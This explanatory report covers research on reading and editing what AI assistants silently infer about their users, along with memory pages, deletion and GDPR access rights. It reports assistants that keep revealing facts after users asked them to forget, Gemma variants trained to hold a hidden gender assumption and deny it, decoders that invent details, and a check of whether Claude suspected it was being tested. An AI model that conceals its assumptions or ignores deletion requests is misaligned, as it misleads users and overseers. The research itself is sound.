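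Llama 3.1 then answered each combination, and the researchers kept those in which its revealed belief matched the instruction. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, they kept about 79,000 of 399,000 combinations, or 20%. They filtered the data because a model can receive a fact about the user without using it, and a decoder trained on such cases would learn to report facts that had no effect on the answer. The filtered collection is called SynthSys. Two stronger models rechecked each case and wrote questions and correct answers about it.

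The decoder starts as a copy of Llama. Its input is a row of question marks followed by a question about the user, and the researchers replace the activations at the question marks with those they recorded from the subject model. They then adjust a small set of added weights to maximize

E[log p(r | q, h)]

where h is the recorded activations, q the question and r the correct answer. The subject model itself doesn't change.

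The researchers recorded activations only over the user's question, leaving out the instruction that revealed the attribute. A question about calories looks the same whoever asks it, so the decoder has to use information that Llama carried forward from the instruction. This is a stricter test than the role-played conversations used for early probes, where the user's own words revealed the attribute. It doesn't fully answer Garg's objection, since Llama might carry the words forward without assuming anything, but the filter kept only cases where Llama also acted on the information.

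### What it could read

Choi and colleagues kept six attributes out of training, including gender, age group and marital status. On most of their tests, the decoder read these about as well as, or better than, asking Llama directly. The main exception was a set of invented self-descriptions full of strong hints, such as a love of kimchi stew, where asking Llama for the user's country, occupation or religion worked better.

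On the real conversations in PRISM, the decoder for the smaller Llama matched Llama's revealed belief about gender 73% of the time and participants' stated gender 61% of the time. If the decoder were only good at judging people's gender, it should have matched their stated gender at least as often as it matched Llama's belief. The gap suggests that the decoder picks up Llama's assumptions, including the wrong ones.

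The decoder might instead be inferring the user's gender itself from traces of the conversation. Because it is a modified copy of Llama, it would probably make the same mistakes as Llama, so agreement between the two can't show which of them made the inference.

The decoder also predicted revealed beliefs better than a linear probe trained on participants' stated gender. The two were trained on different labels, which may explain much of the gap. The result is still a reason for caution about the common practice of training probes on the truth about users and then treating the readings as the model's beliefs.

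### Why reading needed one layer and steering needed all of them

Choi and colleagues tested whether the decoder had found something that affects behavior by using it to design edits to Llama's activations. Suppose Llama treats a user as a woman. The researchers write ten question-and-answer pairs that describe a man, then adjust the activations in 20 small steps so that the decoder becomes more likely to give those answers. They put the edited activations back into Llama and check whether it now answers as if the user were a man.

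Neither a decoder that reads one middle layer nor one that reads every layer was clearly better at reading Llama's beliefs about the user. Steering with the single-layer decoder changed its reported belief as intended but changed Llama's behavior much less. Steering through all the layers worked well for most of the attribute values tested. Even then, the decoder's report followed Llama's behavior closely for gender but less closely for other attributes.

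Part of the reason may be that the layers below a single-layer edit still pass the original information on to the answer. The procedure also searches for any change that alters the decoder's output, including changes that have no effect on Llama. Covering every layer isn't enough, though. Another decoder used the keys and values, which are the numbers each layer uses to look up earlier text. It decoded beliefs about as well as the others, but edits based on it couldn't steer Llama's answers.

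Successful steering doesn't prove that the training labels were right, either. A decoder trained on the unfiltered data was generally no better at reading beliefs than one trained on the filtered data, and sometimes worse, but it steered almost identically.

Choi and colleagues therefore also tried edits that were chosen without the decoder. They traced which neurons (individual units inside the network) led Llama to infer a user's country, and found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. When they turned up the France neurons, Llama became more likely to write "France" in a fact box about the user, and the decoder's report changed accordingly, even though it had not been trained on edits like these. The single-layer decoder tracked the edits as well as the all-layer one did, which suggests that the single-layer decoder reads beliefs adequately but is a poor guide to where to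 edit.

This is better evidence than the 73%, because the researchers caused the change themselves while the user's words stayed the same. But a fact box is close to a direct question, so the test doesn't show that editing the same neurons would change which phone contract Llama recommends.

### Learning a user vector that can be read and written

Holmov and colleagues trained one representation for both reading and editing, in a method they call Belief Self-Distillation. It produces a list of 128 numbers, v, which summarizes what the model assumes about its user:

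v = Ah

Here h is the activations at the last token of a conversation, and A is a table of weights that compresses them by a factor of 32. The researchers then run a second copy of the same model. This copy receives a multiple-choice question about the user but never sees the conversation. They add the summary to its activations through another table, B:

h̃ = h′ + Bv

In this equation, h′ is the second copy's own activations and h̃ is the edited version. The second copy can learn about this particular user only through v. Training adjusts A and B, and leaves the language model alone, to minimize

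L = E[Σ b ln(b ÷ b̂)]

where b is the probabilities the model gives to the answers when it can see the conversation, and b̂ is the second copy's probabilities. The sum inside the brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets match.

Suppose the model reads Marta's chat and gives "low income" a probability of 0.6, "middle" 0.3 and "high" 0.1 (these numbers are invented). A second copy with no information about Marta might give each option a probability of one third, for a loss of 0.20. If v changes the second copy's probabilities to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.02. The target is the model's own answer, so calculating the loss doesn't require knowing what Marta earns.

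The training data came from about 58,000 conversations and prompts. About 27,000 were real chats, and the rest were adversarial prompts that supplied user traits rare in ordinary chats. Probes on the 128 numbers recovered the model's beliefs nearly as well as probes on the full activations, with F1 scores within 4% of each other.

Editing made a much bigger difference. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding a direction through B changed 78% of the model's answers about the targeted attribute. Ordinary steering of the same size changed 21%, and a random vector changed 13%. The advantage was smaller in the other two models, at 23 percentage points for OLMo-3 and 13 for Qwen3. Qwen3 was also easy to disturb, since random vectors changed 27% of its answers.

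The edits weren't very selective. Changing one attribute in Llama also changed its answers about the other 12 attributes 37% of the time on average. That is more often than ordinary steering changed its target attribute. Some spillover may be reasonable, since a model that infers Marta is rich may also revise its guess about her education. But an auditor who edited her inferred income and saw different phone contracts couldn't be sure that the inferred income caused the difference.

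The 78% also measures answers to the kind of question used in training. Holmov and colleagues give examples of edits changing a story's main character or a film recommendation, but they don't measure how common such changes are. The multiple-choice questions also ask the model directly, an approach that often failed for gender in the larger Llama. If a model's answers about its user don't match how it treats the user, this method will learn the answers rather than the treatment.

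### Stated facts are a poor guide to inferences

Holmov and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained on plain statements about users can detect beliefs that arise in ordinary conversation. They made 15,000 short prompts, each with a statement about the user followed by an unrelated task. They then compared probes trained on these prompts with probes trained on natural conversations. The table gives F1 scores for Llama.

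| Training data for the probe | Tested on explicit statements | Tested on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statements | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Natural conversations, full activations | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Natural conversations, 128-number summary | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The other two models showed the same fall, from 0.98 to about 0.40. Part of the fall probably comes from the labels, since the right answer in the first column is what the user stated, while in the second it is the model's own guess, which may be uncertain. Still, the probes trained on natural conversations kept most of their accuracy on both kinds of text. Near-perfect accuracy on explicit statements doesn't guarantee accuracy on chats like Marta's, as was also the case for the probes that Neplenbroek and colleagues trained on short introductions.

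Only about 20% of each user's summary was specific to that user. The average summary describes a default user, whom all three models represent as male, European and middle-income, though with little confidence. But Llama's stories about its users had mostly female main characters, so a model may have no single default, and an auditor's findings can depend on how they ask. The default also reflects the conversations that Holmov and colleagues used.

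The attributes they studied included the user's apparent intentions. They found that a model's assumption about whether the user means well affects whether it refuses a harmful request.

### Tracing an answer to concepts

Someone who reads a Transluce decoder's answer has no way to see what it is based on. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, made the answers easier to check by restricting what the decoder receives. An encoder first turns the activations at each token into a short list of active concepts:

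a′ = W₂ TopK(W₁a + b)

W₁ scores each of 32,768 concepts, TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W₂ converts the result into input for the decoder. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer. The researchers trained the encoder and decoder to predict web text from Llama's activations, then trained the decoder on SynthSys with gender and age left out.

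With enough web text, this system matched an unrestricted decoder on the two missing attributes, even though it received far less of the activations. In one case, the instructions described the user as a woman, and she asked about brain fog. The active concepts included one for words such as "her", "girl" and "she", which is easy to connect to the answer "female". For a male user, the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

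Nobody in that conversation was called Jeff. An automated process labeled each concept based on the text that activates it most strongly, so "Jeff" may be a narrow label for something like men's names. An auditor who already knew the answer would find that explanation plausible, but one who didn't might take "Luis" as a sign that the model had inferred the user spoke Spanish.

The concepts are more useful as a cross-check. Llama often ranks 9.11 as larger than 9.9. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder what else Llama was considering, it mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were active more than 90% of the time. Earlier research had shown that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the mistake. Three methods, including an edit, pointed to the same cause. No one has published equally complete evidence about an assumption a model makes about its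 user.

### Descriptions without a question

All these methods require someone to think of the right question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement. Their system, which they built at Anthropic, uses two language models. One turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards a small error:

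L = E‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The model V writes the description, and the model R rebuilds the activation. The finished systems accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The descriptions mentioned traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the context implied them, even though no one had labeled the users.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written entirely in English. The decoder's descriptions suggested that Claude had wrongly inferred that the user's first language was Russian, even before the message mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", Claude still replied in Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and later found such examples.

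The same pattern appeared in four other conversations, in which Claude switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. A probe for native language might have caught this, but only if someone had thought to train one. These descriptions are therefore especially useful for finding assumptions no one has thought of, which an auditor can then test in other ways.

Researchers can also edit the descriptions. In one experiment, they rewrote a description of a planned rhyme so that it ended in "mouse" instead of "rabbit", turned both versions back into activations, and steered Claude with the difference. The steering worked about half the time. In principle, an auditor could change "short of money" to "comfortably off" in the same way and see whether Claude's advice to Marta changed, but the published edits weren't about users.

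### When the description is invented

Anthropic's descriptions contain false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which further training didn't reduce. The false claims usually fit the subject of the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, a description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

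Money trouble would be worth following up if the descriptions of Marta's letter mentioned it at token after token, but a single mention of a debt to a named bank would not be. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the text. An auditor can check "the user mentions late rent" against the letter, but has nothing to compare directly with "the assistant thinks this user is poor".

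*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that even if an activation can be reconstructed well from its description, the description might only identify the activation, as a barcode identifies a product without describing what is in the box. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

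The style of the descriptions also comes partly from Claude. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the system on summaries in which Claude imagined what a language model would be thinking about as it read a text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. A sentence about what the model "suspects" may therefore partly reflect Claude's idea of how models think.

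Asking a decoder questions can make its inventions harder to spot, because a question suggests an answer. When the researchers retrained their system to answer questions, rewording a question could shift its scores by about 10%. When asked about a request involving electronic locks, one version made up an explanation about memorable brand names. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks Marta is poor, the decoder may answer "yes" only because that is plausible. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), which calls decoders of this kind activation oracles, argues that their answers need a measure of confidence. It also cites evidence that multiple-choice and yes-or-no formats are more informative than free text.

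The system in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) first reconstructs the original text from an activation, and a separate model then answers questions about that reconstruction. An auditor can read the reconstruction and catch errors in it. However, the separate model could add its own inferences about the user. It could infer from "my rent will be late" that Marta is poor, even if her assistant never did.

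### Tests where the words give nothing away

In a related problem, usually called *text inversion*, a decoder reconstructs the words the model is processing and bases its answer on them. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a good way to test for this. Researchers train several copies of a model to each hide a different secret word, then give every copy the same message. A decoder that names the right secret can't have found it in the message.

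*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) reports a test of this kind for gender. It used two versions of Gemma 2, one trained to assume that every user is a man and the other to assume that every user is a woman. Both were trained not to admit this. The prompts were generic, so Garg's word counter should do no better than chance. A question-answering decoder identified the assumed gender 91% of the time. This is some of the clearest evidence that a decoder can read an assumption about the user that isn't in the text. But it is an easy case, because training had built the assumption firmly into the model, whereas Marta's assistant would have to infer her gender from a few hints.

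A method that needed no training did slightly better, at 94%. Balasubramanian and Feizi gave an AI agent a database of 26 million activations paired with the text that produced them, and simple tools for comparing and subtracting activations. For gender, the agent compared the altered model with the original, which an auditor of an ordinary chat couldn't do without such a pair.

They also tested whether each method could detect a given concept in a text. When many of the texts without the concept were on unrelated topics, the decoder's AUC was 0.877, close to the agent's 0.892. When all of them were on related topics, the decoder's AUC fell to 0.756 and the agent's only to 0.856, probably because the decoder had relied in part on the general topic. In Marta's case, the decoder could wrongly indicate that the model believes she has little money when the conversation was only about cheap food.

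### Training a model to explain itself

Decoders usually start as copies of the model they read, and there is some evidence that this helps. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict the results of experiments on a model. In one task, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, and the trained models had to predict what it would answer without the hint. In another, they had to predict how an edit to the model's activations would change its output.

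| Model making the prediction | Removing a hint | Editing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 9% | 5% |

The percentages are for fully correct predictions. Training made by far the largest difference, which fits the poor results from simply asking assistants what affected their answers. A model trained this way might one day answer Marta's question, "Would you recommend the same contract if I hadn't mentioned my rent?" Li and colleagues mention inferred user traits only as a possible future use, and warn that in high-stakes cases people must check such explanations with more rigorous methods. Marta could easily check the answer by deleting the sentence about her rent and asking for a recommendation again.

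### Getting from open models to Marta's assistant

Most of these results come from small models that anyone can download. Belief Self-Distillation has been tried on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at one layer each, and covers only 13 attributes. Choi and colleagues also trained a decoder for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Anthropic's work on Claude is the main exception, but it required access to Claude's activations, which outsiders don't have.

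Even with access, describing every activation in a conversation would take a lot of computation. Anthropic's system writes about 500 tokens to describe one activation, so a 10,000-token conversation would need about 5 million tokens of description. The researchers consider conversations much longer than that impractical. Training a version for Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Anthropic has released trained systems for several open models, so other researchers can use them without repeating the training.

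No published study appears to have used a decoder to examine what a deployed assistant with memory has inferred about its users. Zhong and colleagues gave commercial models short memory files, but studied the models' answers and not their activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their system on real Claude conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on them, but used these conversations only for comparison while looking for signs that Claude suspected a test. Anthropic could presumably search similar conversations for Claude's assumptions about users.

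An outside researcher could put a copy of Marta's memory summary into an open model's context and run a decoder with and without the line about her budget. This would show how the line changes the open model's latent user model, but ChatGPT might treat the same line differently.

Regular use of decoders would also create a privacy problem. Holmov and colleagues warn that someone could use their method to profile people. A provider that ran a decoder over Marta's chats and kept the output would have a written record of the model's passing assumption about her income, which might be false.

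## Do people understand and correct the profile when they see it?

Few users will train a probe or a decoder themselves, but someone else can train one and show them the result. Chen and colleagues put a dashboard beside a chat window to show their probes' current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage. All four started as "unknown". Users could click an arrow to fix an attribute, such as setting gender to 100% male, and the chatbot would rewrite its answer with its activations steered to match.

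### A live view of the latent user model

Nineteen people tried the dashboard, 11 women and 8 men. Sixteen were students or researchers, and all had used chatbots before. They asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They had a plain chatbot for one task, a read-only dashboard for another, and a dashboard with controls for the third.

Participants rated their wish to see the user model at 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, and their wish to use the controls at 6.0. They were more willing to use the full dashboard in future than the plain chatbot. Novelty may explain some of this interest, since nobody tried a dashboard with made-up readings for comparison.

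After six turns of conversation, the dashboard's estimates of age, gender and education matched participants' own reports 78% of the time. Over whole conversations, average accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. Among the six women whose chats ran past four turns, the dashboard misclassified three as men. One had asked for camping ideas, one had mentioned enjoying outdoor activities, and one had said she didn't own any dresses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between men and women could be due to chance in such a small group, but the mistakes follow familiar stereotypes.

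Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of its profile of them. But an accurate profile didn't always lead to better answers. One woman got better advice after setting her gender to male, and was sad that the best settings didn't match her. Three participants found that the chatbot gave more detail when the user's gender was set to male. A man planning ten days in the Maldives lowered the socioeconomic status in his profile and received an eight-day itinerary, a bias the researchers hadn't expected.

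One man kept getting suggestions for dresses while the dashboard classed him as a woman. He could see that the dashboard had his gender wrong but correctly showed what the chatbot had inferred. This is an advantage of involving users in an audit, because they know the truth about themselves and can see how the assistant treats them.

Five participants found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred, and seven worried about privacy. One participant pointed out that a person with little money might dislike having to mark themselves as "low". Another said that if the user model was always there, she would rather be able to see and adjust it.

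### More trust, but the same choices

Chen and colleagues had no separate control group. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) had one, but it studied the assistant's traits, not the user's. Its results therefore can't show how well people understand what an assistant has inferred about them, though they do show how a readout of activations can affect someone's trust.

Eighty adults in the USA wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot and predicted how empathetic, honest or sycophantic it would be. The researchers compared these predictions with scores from the model's activations. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that could be analyzed. They expected more empathy, encouragement and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the scores indicated.

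Higher predictions went with higher scores for every trait, so the predictions weren't blind guesses. The scores are rough, though, and the researchers acknowledge that converting the predictions and scores to a common scale may have made the predictions look more extreme.

About half of the participants then saw a chart of their chatbot's scores before talking to it. They rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and trusted the chatbot more than the control group did (5.60 versus 5.13). But they revised their instructions no more often than the control group, produced chatbots with similar personalities, and were no more confident that they could predict unintended behavior.

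The difference in trust may be due to chance, because it was the only significant one among ten comparisons and trust didn't rise significantly more in one group than in the other during the study. If the difference is real, designers of memory pages should worry that people could come to trust an assistant more without using the page to correct anything.

### What users know about memory

Little data exists on how many people ever open their memory page. Interviews suggest that many don't know what they would find there. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27 for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. Some thought memory lasted only for one chat, and others thought their chats became part of the model's training data. One had switched memory on but never opened the page, and another, an AI researcher, had never used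 the feature.

These misunderstandings could lead to different mistakes. If Marta thinks the assistant forgets everything when she closes a chat, she has no reason to look for a memory page. If she thinks the model was trained on her letter, she may see no point in deleting a note. One participant doubted that deleting a memory in the app would remove it from the company's database.

Participants asked to see what the system had inferred, how confident it was, and which memory it had used for an answer. ChatGPT's Sources list now partly meets the last request.

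Chen, Molina and colleagues interviewed 20 ChatGPT users for *AI Never Forgets* (2026). Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them. Participants also thought its memory was detailed and accurate, which might make them slower to question a plausible but false entry.

Even people who look at their profile may struggle to act on what they find. In *Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) walked through several products' privacy settings and found the control they offered was often ambiguous.

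Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had wanted an AI to forget something. They sorted the information into 15 categories, some of which, such as emotionally vulnerable experiences, aren't on the usual lists of sensitive data. A product that filters out only health, religion and politics would miss these. The survey included only people who had wanted something forgotten, so it can't show how common the wish is.

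The researchers then built a tool that lets users choose categories in advance and keeps any conversation in those categories out of memory. Fifteen people who compared it with deleting memories afterwards found it easier to use and more trustworthy, and they better understood what the system would remember. Because the tool blocks whole conversations, it should also prevent inferences from them. If Marta chose a category that covered debts, her landlord letter would stay out of memory, but her request for cheap meals might not.

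### Two older kinds of profile

Researchers working on educational software faced a similar problem. A tutoring program keeps a *learner model*, an estimate of what a student knows, and in the 1990s researchers began showing these models to students. *Did I Say What I Think I Said, and Do You Agree with Me?* (Bull and Pain, 1995) describes a language tutor that displayed its confidence in the student's knowledge beside the student's own confidence. When the two differed, the student and the program could negotiate, and the student could try to change the program's estimate by answering a test question.

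Showing confidence and evidence carries over well to assistants, but the negotiation does so less well. A test can determine whether a student knows a grammar rule, but not what Marta's income is. She knows that best, so the assistant should normally accept her correction.

Advertising profiles are a closer match to an AI assistant's profile of its user, since companies infer them from behavior and profit from using them. For *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, the Pew Research Center (2019) directed 963 adult Facebook users in the USA to the page listing their interests and traits, and 74% hadn't known the list existed. Once they saw it, 59% said it reflected their interests and 27% said it didn't, while 51% were uncomfortable that Facebook had made it. A profile page in the settings may therefore be of little use to people unless something directs them to it.

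These pages also omitted some information. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2015) sent simulated users to websites about substance abuse. Google then showed them different ads, but its settings page didn't reflect the change. *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) found that Facebook's page left out data-broker attributes that advertisers could use for targeting.

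When Datta and colleagues removed an interest in dating from simulated users' Google profiles, those users saw fewer dating ads. Auditors could test an assistant the same way, by changing the information it has about a test account and comparing the memory page and the answers before and after.

### Should the page show every guess?

Companies have a reason to hide their systems' guesses about users. Willison quotes Mikhail Parakhin, who used to run Microsoft's Bing, as saying that his team planned to let people see and edit their profiles but hid them after users reacted badly to lines such as "Has narcissistic tendencies". Hiding the profiles avoided complaints, but it also prevented the people best placed to correct the guesses from seeing them. It would have been better not to store such judgments.

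A more serious objection is that people will be overwhelmed. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking users to approve each memory before the system saves it, but they warn that more control can bring more mental effort and fatigue. Asking only about inferences would help. In the ChatGPT files that Dash and colleagues studied, users who had any memories would typically have had about seven lines to approve, which seems manageable. However, the system would have to identify its own inferences, and a model can mislabel a guess as a fact.

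A partial list may also reassure people too much. If Marta sees five harmless lines, she may assume there is nothing else. The omissions from advertising pages suggest this is a real risk. A short warning that the page is incomplete is better than nothing, but saying what kinds of information are missing would be more useful.

On a shared phone, even a wrong guess can do harm, because a parent or partner who sees it may believe, for example, that the user is pregnant or gay. Requiring a passcode to view sensitive inferences would reduce this risk without hiding them from the user, though it wouldn't help someone whose partner knows the code.

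The case for showing stored inferences is strong, because they can affect answers for months and the user can often spot a mistake at once. The case for showing a live readout of activations is weaker, because the readout changes from message to message and was wrong about many of the women who tried it. It should at least carry a label like "what the chatbot currently assumes", so that users don't mistake it for a settled judgment about them.

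### Does a correction take effect?

Correcting a profile does little good if the assistant keeps using the old information. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens after requests made in conversation, such as asking an assistant to forget a medical examination. They created 50 long, invented chat histories containing 135 such requests, and a control copy of each history with small talk in place of the requests. Comparing the two shows whether a system forgot the examination when asked or never stored it.

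To pass, a system had to remember the fact in the control copy and stop revealing it after the request, even when probed with five kinds of question. It also had to retain three unrelated facts and still be able to learn similar information later. No system met all these conditions for more than two of the 135 requests, and most met them for none.

This is a harsh standard. A request about a single fact involves 11 questions, so a system that got each one right 90% of the time would pass only about 0.9¹¹, or 31%, of such requests if its errors were independent. But the systems also did badly on the separate parts. These are some of the results with GPT-5.6 Luna as the underlying model:

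| Memory system | Remembered the fact in the control | Forgot it on request | Kept unrelated facts | Resisted probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 84% | 27% | 73% | 28% |
| LangMem | 50% | 38% | 20% | 26% |
| Mem0 | 90% | 9% | 80% | 5% |
| SimpleMem | 93% | 16% | 83% | 19% |

For most questions in the last three columns, a system earned credit only if the same question drew the information from the control copy. LangMem's 20% is therefore partly due to poor memory, though it also deleted facts that nobody had asked it to forget. Several systems had no way to delete anything and stored the request to forget as another message.

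Replacing a fact worked better than removing it. With the two stronger models, every system gave the user's new value at least 62% of the time. However, the systems often kept the old value in storage and revealed it when probed. This supports having Marta enter her true income instead of just deleting the line about a tight budget, though the system may still store the old guess.

Thirteen requests concerned inferences, such as how long someone had lived at their current address. The user had never stated this, but it followed from other facts. A system could comply by deleting those facts or by no longer drawing the conclusion from them. Marta would probably prefer the second, since she still needs the letter to her landlord.

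Xie and colleagues studied research systems and didn't test manual deletion. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives single examples from commercial products in August 2026. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, a user deleted a fact from the saved memories and asked the assistant to forget it, but Copilot mentioned the fact again because it was still in the chat history. In Gemini, a user deleted every message that mentioned Paris. The remaining answers still referred to the Seine and the Louvre, and when the user asked for help with a job application, Gemini named Paris as the preferred city.

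Ohrimenko's remedy is to record which messages were in the context when the model wrote each reply. Deleting message m then removes a whole set of messages:

D(m) = {m} ∪ D(m′) for every reply m′ written with m in its context

The system deletes the message, every reply that could have drawn on it, every later reply that could have drawn on those, and so on. To avoid deleting almost everything, it puts only the most relevant earlier messages into each context.

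In a test on invented people with the small model GPT-5 nano, Ohrimenko measured how much of the wording of the correct answers appeared in the model's answers. Under the new method, this share fell from 91% to 16% for deleted facts, close to the 10% for a model with no memory, and hardly changed for facts the user wanted to keep. With an ordinary memory, the share for deleted facts fell only from 83% to 77%.

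A profile written from many chats would need the same kind of record. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a claim about the user may stay active after the conversation it came from is gone, and describes reliably removing such claims as an open problem.

Deletion can also leave traces. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) describes a memory inside the open model Gemma 3 that tracks which stored rows came from each exchange, so it can exclude them later. The model revealed fewer deleted answers than when it was only told to forget, but an attack could still detect that some of the deleted records had existed.

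Jarin and colleagues ran the closest test of manual deletion in several commercial products, and could still get deleted details from ChatGPT and Copilot by asking for them directly. No published study appears to have measured whether correcting a false inference on a memory page changes the advice a person later receives.

### A test Marta could run

Marta could measure this herself by comparing answers in temporary chats before and after the correction. She should use her own account, because answers can differ elsewhere. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) got Tesla 93% of the time when they asked for company recommendations through the developer interface, but real users asking from their own accounts got it 35% of the time.

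1. Before correcting anything, she asks how much to spend on a phone contract each month, in 20 separate chats that use her memories.
2. She asks the same question in 20 "Unpersonalized" chats.
3. She corrects the line about her budget, waits a few days for the change to spread, and repeats the first step.
4. She asks for a meal plan to check that the assistant still knows about her night shifts, and for a short description of her circumstances for a flat application, to see whether money trouble comes up.

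She can then calculate how much of the difference the correction removed:

share removed = (after − before) ÷ (unpersonalized − before)

Suppose the average recommendation was €14 before the correction, €19 after it and €24 without personalization. The correction removed half of the €10 difference between the original and unpersonalized averages. If those two averages are nearly equal, the profile wasn't affecting this answer much and the formula is useless. If individual answers vary widely, 20 answers per group may be too few.

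ChatGPT might still be using the old line, the landlord letter, or another fact about her, such as a stated preference for cheap food, so the remaining €5 doesn't prove that the correction failed. She could remove these one at a time and repeat the test after each removal. She should also repeat it a few weeks later, because the background process may have read the letter again and put the tight budget back.

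## What does the law entitle users and regulators to see?

The law can sometimes require the company to show Marta its records, whereas her phone-contract test can only suggest that her assistant still treats her as short of money. If the company has stored the line "is on a tight budget", which the system inferred and she never wrote, she has good grounds in the EU for obtaining and correcting it, and often for having it erased. Her legal grounds are much weaker if the assumption exists only in the model's activations.

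### Is an inference personal data?

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The information doesn't have to be true or come from that person. Marta is clearly identifiable when a line is stored under her account. Lawyers have argued more about whether a conclusion about a person "relates to" them as a fact does.

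The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, at first took a narrow view of what counts as personal data. In *YS* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see an internal document in which an official had analyzed their cases. The Court held that the facts about them were personal data but the legal analysis wasn't. One reason was that applicants couldn't check a legal analysis for accuracy and have it corrected, as they could with a fact.

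The Court interpreted "personal data" much more broadly in *Nowak* (2017). A trainee accountant in Ireland had failed an exam and asked for his script. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, because the term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts. Information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect.

The closest case to Marta's is the CJEU's *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023), in which a man asked a credit agency for a copy of his data. The Court counted an assessment of someone's creditworthiness or ability to pay as personal data, even though the company produces it rather than collecting it. "Is on a tight budget" is very nearly an assessment of ability to pay, so it is fairly safe to treat a stored inference about a user as personal data. The Court hasn't overruled *YS*, which might still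 let a company withhold its general reasoning, such as the instructions it gives a model for writing profiles.

### Getting a copy

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a user can ask whether a company processes data about them and get a first copy of that data free. The company normally has a month to answer, and can take two more for complex requests. The user doesn't have to give a reason. In 2023 the CJEU held that a German patient could have his dental records even if he wanted them for a claim against the dentist.

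The copy has to reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly. According to the *F.F.* judgment, it can include extracts from documents or databases if the person needs them to exercise their rights. A memory summary that leaves out part of the profile doesn't meet that standard, and neither does an export without memory entries, such as the ChatGPT exports that Zaman and Hoque described. The download button doesn't set the limits of the right, so Marta should write to the company and name what she wants:

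- every saved memory and the full synthesized memory, including anything the summary omits
- classifications attached to her account, such as an age group or advertising topics
- any available information about where each item came from

The last request relies on a rule that entitles people to learn the source of data a company didn't collect from them. Marta could argue that an inference is such data, so the company must tell her that the line about her budget came from the letter to her landlord. That argument is plausible but untested for chatbots.

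A stored accusation of harassment against Marta's landlord is his personal data too, and in principle he can ask for it. But even if he learned of it, the company might not be able to tell which accounts mention him, and a full answer could reveal Marta's private conversation. The GDPR limits the right to a copy when providing one would harm other people's rights, so he might get little.

People also have a right to *portability*, which lets them take their data to another service in a machine-readable form. It is narrower than access because it covers only data that the person "provided", and only when the company relies on their consent or a contract to process it. In joint guidance from 2017, European regulators read "provided" to include data a company observes, such as an activity log, but to exclude what it infers. This reading fits the wording and the aim of helping people switch services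 without making a company hand its analysis to a competitor, but the CJEU hasn't settled the point. Marta could therefore see the mistaken line about her budget but might have no right to a version that another assistant can import.

### Correcting or erasing a guess

Article 16 lets people correct inaccurate data. If the profile presents "is on a tight budget" as a fact and it is false, Marta can have it changed, but she may need to prove that it is false. In *Deldits* (2025), a case about a refugee's registered gender, the CJEU accepted that an authority may ask for relevant and sufficient evidence, within reason. For Marta, that could mean sending the company her payslips, which would give it more information about her finances when she thinks it already has too much.

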